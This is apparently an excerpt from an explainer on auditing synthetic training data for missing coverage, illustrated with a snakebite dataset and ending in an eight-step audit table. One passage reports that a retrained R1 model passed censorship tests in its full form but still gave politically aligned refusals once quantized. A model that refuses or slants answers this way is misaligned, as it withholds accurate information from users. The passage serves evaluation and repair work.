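A reviewer has to think of a missing entry before reporting it. If an auditor model writes ten lists of 50 hiking dangers, and each entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being painless snakebites, the chance that any list includes them is about 5%. An auditor that shares the teacher's pretraining or tuning probably gives them a similarly low probability, so it tends to omit what the teacher left out.

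Chen and colleagues found that taking more samples had limited value even on ordinary questions. When the same model made ten varied attempts to list the correct answers, the combined lists contained at most 55% of them. After the model filtered its own suggestions, the result was no better overall than a single attempt.

An auditor model from another company may think of different things, although models' errors correlate across companies too. Checking against an outside source is more dependable. The list-and-check method worked for clinical notes because the transcript contained the missing fact. For a dataset about snakebites, the index of a toxicology textbook could serve as that source. The auditor model would then only have to look up each entry in the dataset, which models do much better than imagining what might be absent.

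### Filling the gap

Once an audit has found a gap, the developer can prompt the teacher for the missing material. *Less is Enough* automates this. For each missing feature, a model writes a few candidate texts from a description of the feature. The method picks one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then shows both to the model, which writes new texts. It keeps only the new texts that activate the feature above a threshold. A model trained on 2,000 of these examples did about as well on an instruction-following test as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method.

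*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies a similar technique to safety training. With the same budget for each approach, generating examples aimed at particular features covered 99.74% of a target list of features. Sampling from an existing safety corpus added coverage slowly once only rare features remained, and generating safety examples at random left a substantial part of the list uncovered. A feature counts as covered if a text activates it, so the 99.74% figure doesn't establish that the texts are correct or that the list includes every danger.

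Aiming for missing items also takes far fewer samples than waiting for rare ones to turn up. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of valid items follow Zipf's law, a long-tailed pattern, the number of samples needed to find *D* different items grows in proportion to *D*^*α*, with *α* above 1. If *α* is 1.5, finding twice as many items takes about 2.8 times as many samples.

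Neither approach helps if the teacher lacks the knowledge. In one of Avestimehr and colleagues' models of retraining, each generation's probability for an item *x* is proportional to:

*Q*(*x*)^*ρ* · *B*(*x*)^(1 − *ρ*) · *e*^(*γs*(*x*))

Here *Q* is the current model and *B* is a fixed base model that keeps it from narrowing. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The score *s* rewards items like those already accepted, with strength *γ*. The base model preserves rare items that both models can produce. But if either model gives an item a probability of zero, the product is zero, and no reward can bring it back. New items have to come from outside, for example from a human expert. For the obscure viper, somebody who treats its bites must write or supply the documents.

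A few dozen human documents may be enough to add a subject to the dataset, and the developer can then have a model rewrite them in other forms. The rewritten versions give a model more practice with the same facts but no new knowledge. The human documents also need to stay in later training sets, because they are protected only if new data is added to the old data instead of replacing it.

Before paying an expert, it is worth trying a different teacher, provided the developer tests it on the gap first. If the new teacher comes from the same base model or learned from the old one's output, it may well have the same gap. To find out whether it does in that subject, the developer can ask both teachers the 20 or 30 questions that the audit identified and have a doctor read the answers, which costs little.

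### Checking the repair

Data added to close a gap needs stricter verification than ordinary data, because correct new material becomes rarer as the gap fills. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 generated documents contain something new and correct, 200 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The dataset gains 10 good documents and 4 bad ones. Later, when only 1 document in 1,000 is new and correct, the dataset gains 1 good document and 4 bad ones, even though the verifier is no worse. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap.

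If models also write the checks, the developer can test those checks against answers known to be right. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for programming problems and discarded every suite that rejected a known correct solution. Before this filtering, the suites wrongly rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. Afterward they wrongly rejected 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites passed the filter. The researchers then repaired the faulty suites by running a correct program and replacing each wrong expected result with the program's output, which yielded 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. The remaining suites wrongly rejected more of the correct programs written by unrelated models, between 6% and 16%.

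For the snakebite data, the equivalent is a small file of questions with answers that a toxicologist has approved, including some unusual ones. A verifier that rejects one of these answers would also remove good rare material. The file should also contain plausible wrong answers, because a verifier that accepts everything would pass a test made only of right ones.

Perplexity tested R1-1776, its retrained version of R1, on a fixed set of questions and found no remaining political censorship. Rager and colleagues also found the 70-billion-parameter version robust in its ordinary form. But when they ran a quantized version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory, their program found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Many people run quantized models, so a developer who tests only the original can't assume that the repair works for them.

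A model that no longer refuses may still give wrong answers, or answers as one-sided as R1's often were in Chinese. The developer needs to have people check the claims in the new answers or compare them with independent sources, and should check new training examples the same way before using them. The same applies to an assistant that has just learned to answer questions about overdoses or viper bites.

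### An order for the audit

Auditors should list what the data ought to cover before they look at the dataset, because people who have already browsed it tend to think of what is in it. Counting examples and comparing them with the list takes little work and can begin before any training. Later tests of the student model need questions that weren't used to generate the data added to fill the gaps. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the student learned those particular answers.

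| Step | What the auditor does | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the target | Has experts and likely users list the subjects, groups and cases that matter, with a minimum for each | Anything that none of them thinks of |
| 2. Count | Labels the data and searches for thin or empty combinations | Attributes that are not on the list, wrong labels, and documents that are present but wrong |
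| 3. Compare | Finds human documents without synthetic neighbours and reads them | Subjects that the human data also lacks, and distinctions that embeddings blur |
| 4. Estimate | Counts singletons in independent samples from the teacher | Everything the teacher cannot produce with that prompt and those settings |
| 5. Look up | Has an unrelated model take entries from an outside source and check the data for each | Omissions in the source, and entries that the model wrongly reports as present |
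| 6. Test the student | Scores required facts as correct, wrong or absent, and searches for refusals in each language and released version | Questions, wordings and languages outside the test |
| 7. Repair | Adds targeted or human-written examples and has an independent source check them | Errors that the source and the new examples share |
| 8. Repeat | Recounts the data, retrains and tests the student with new questions | Gaps that no earlier step brought to light |
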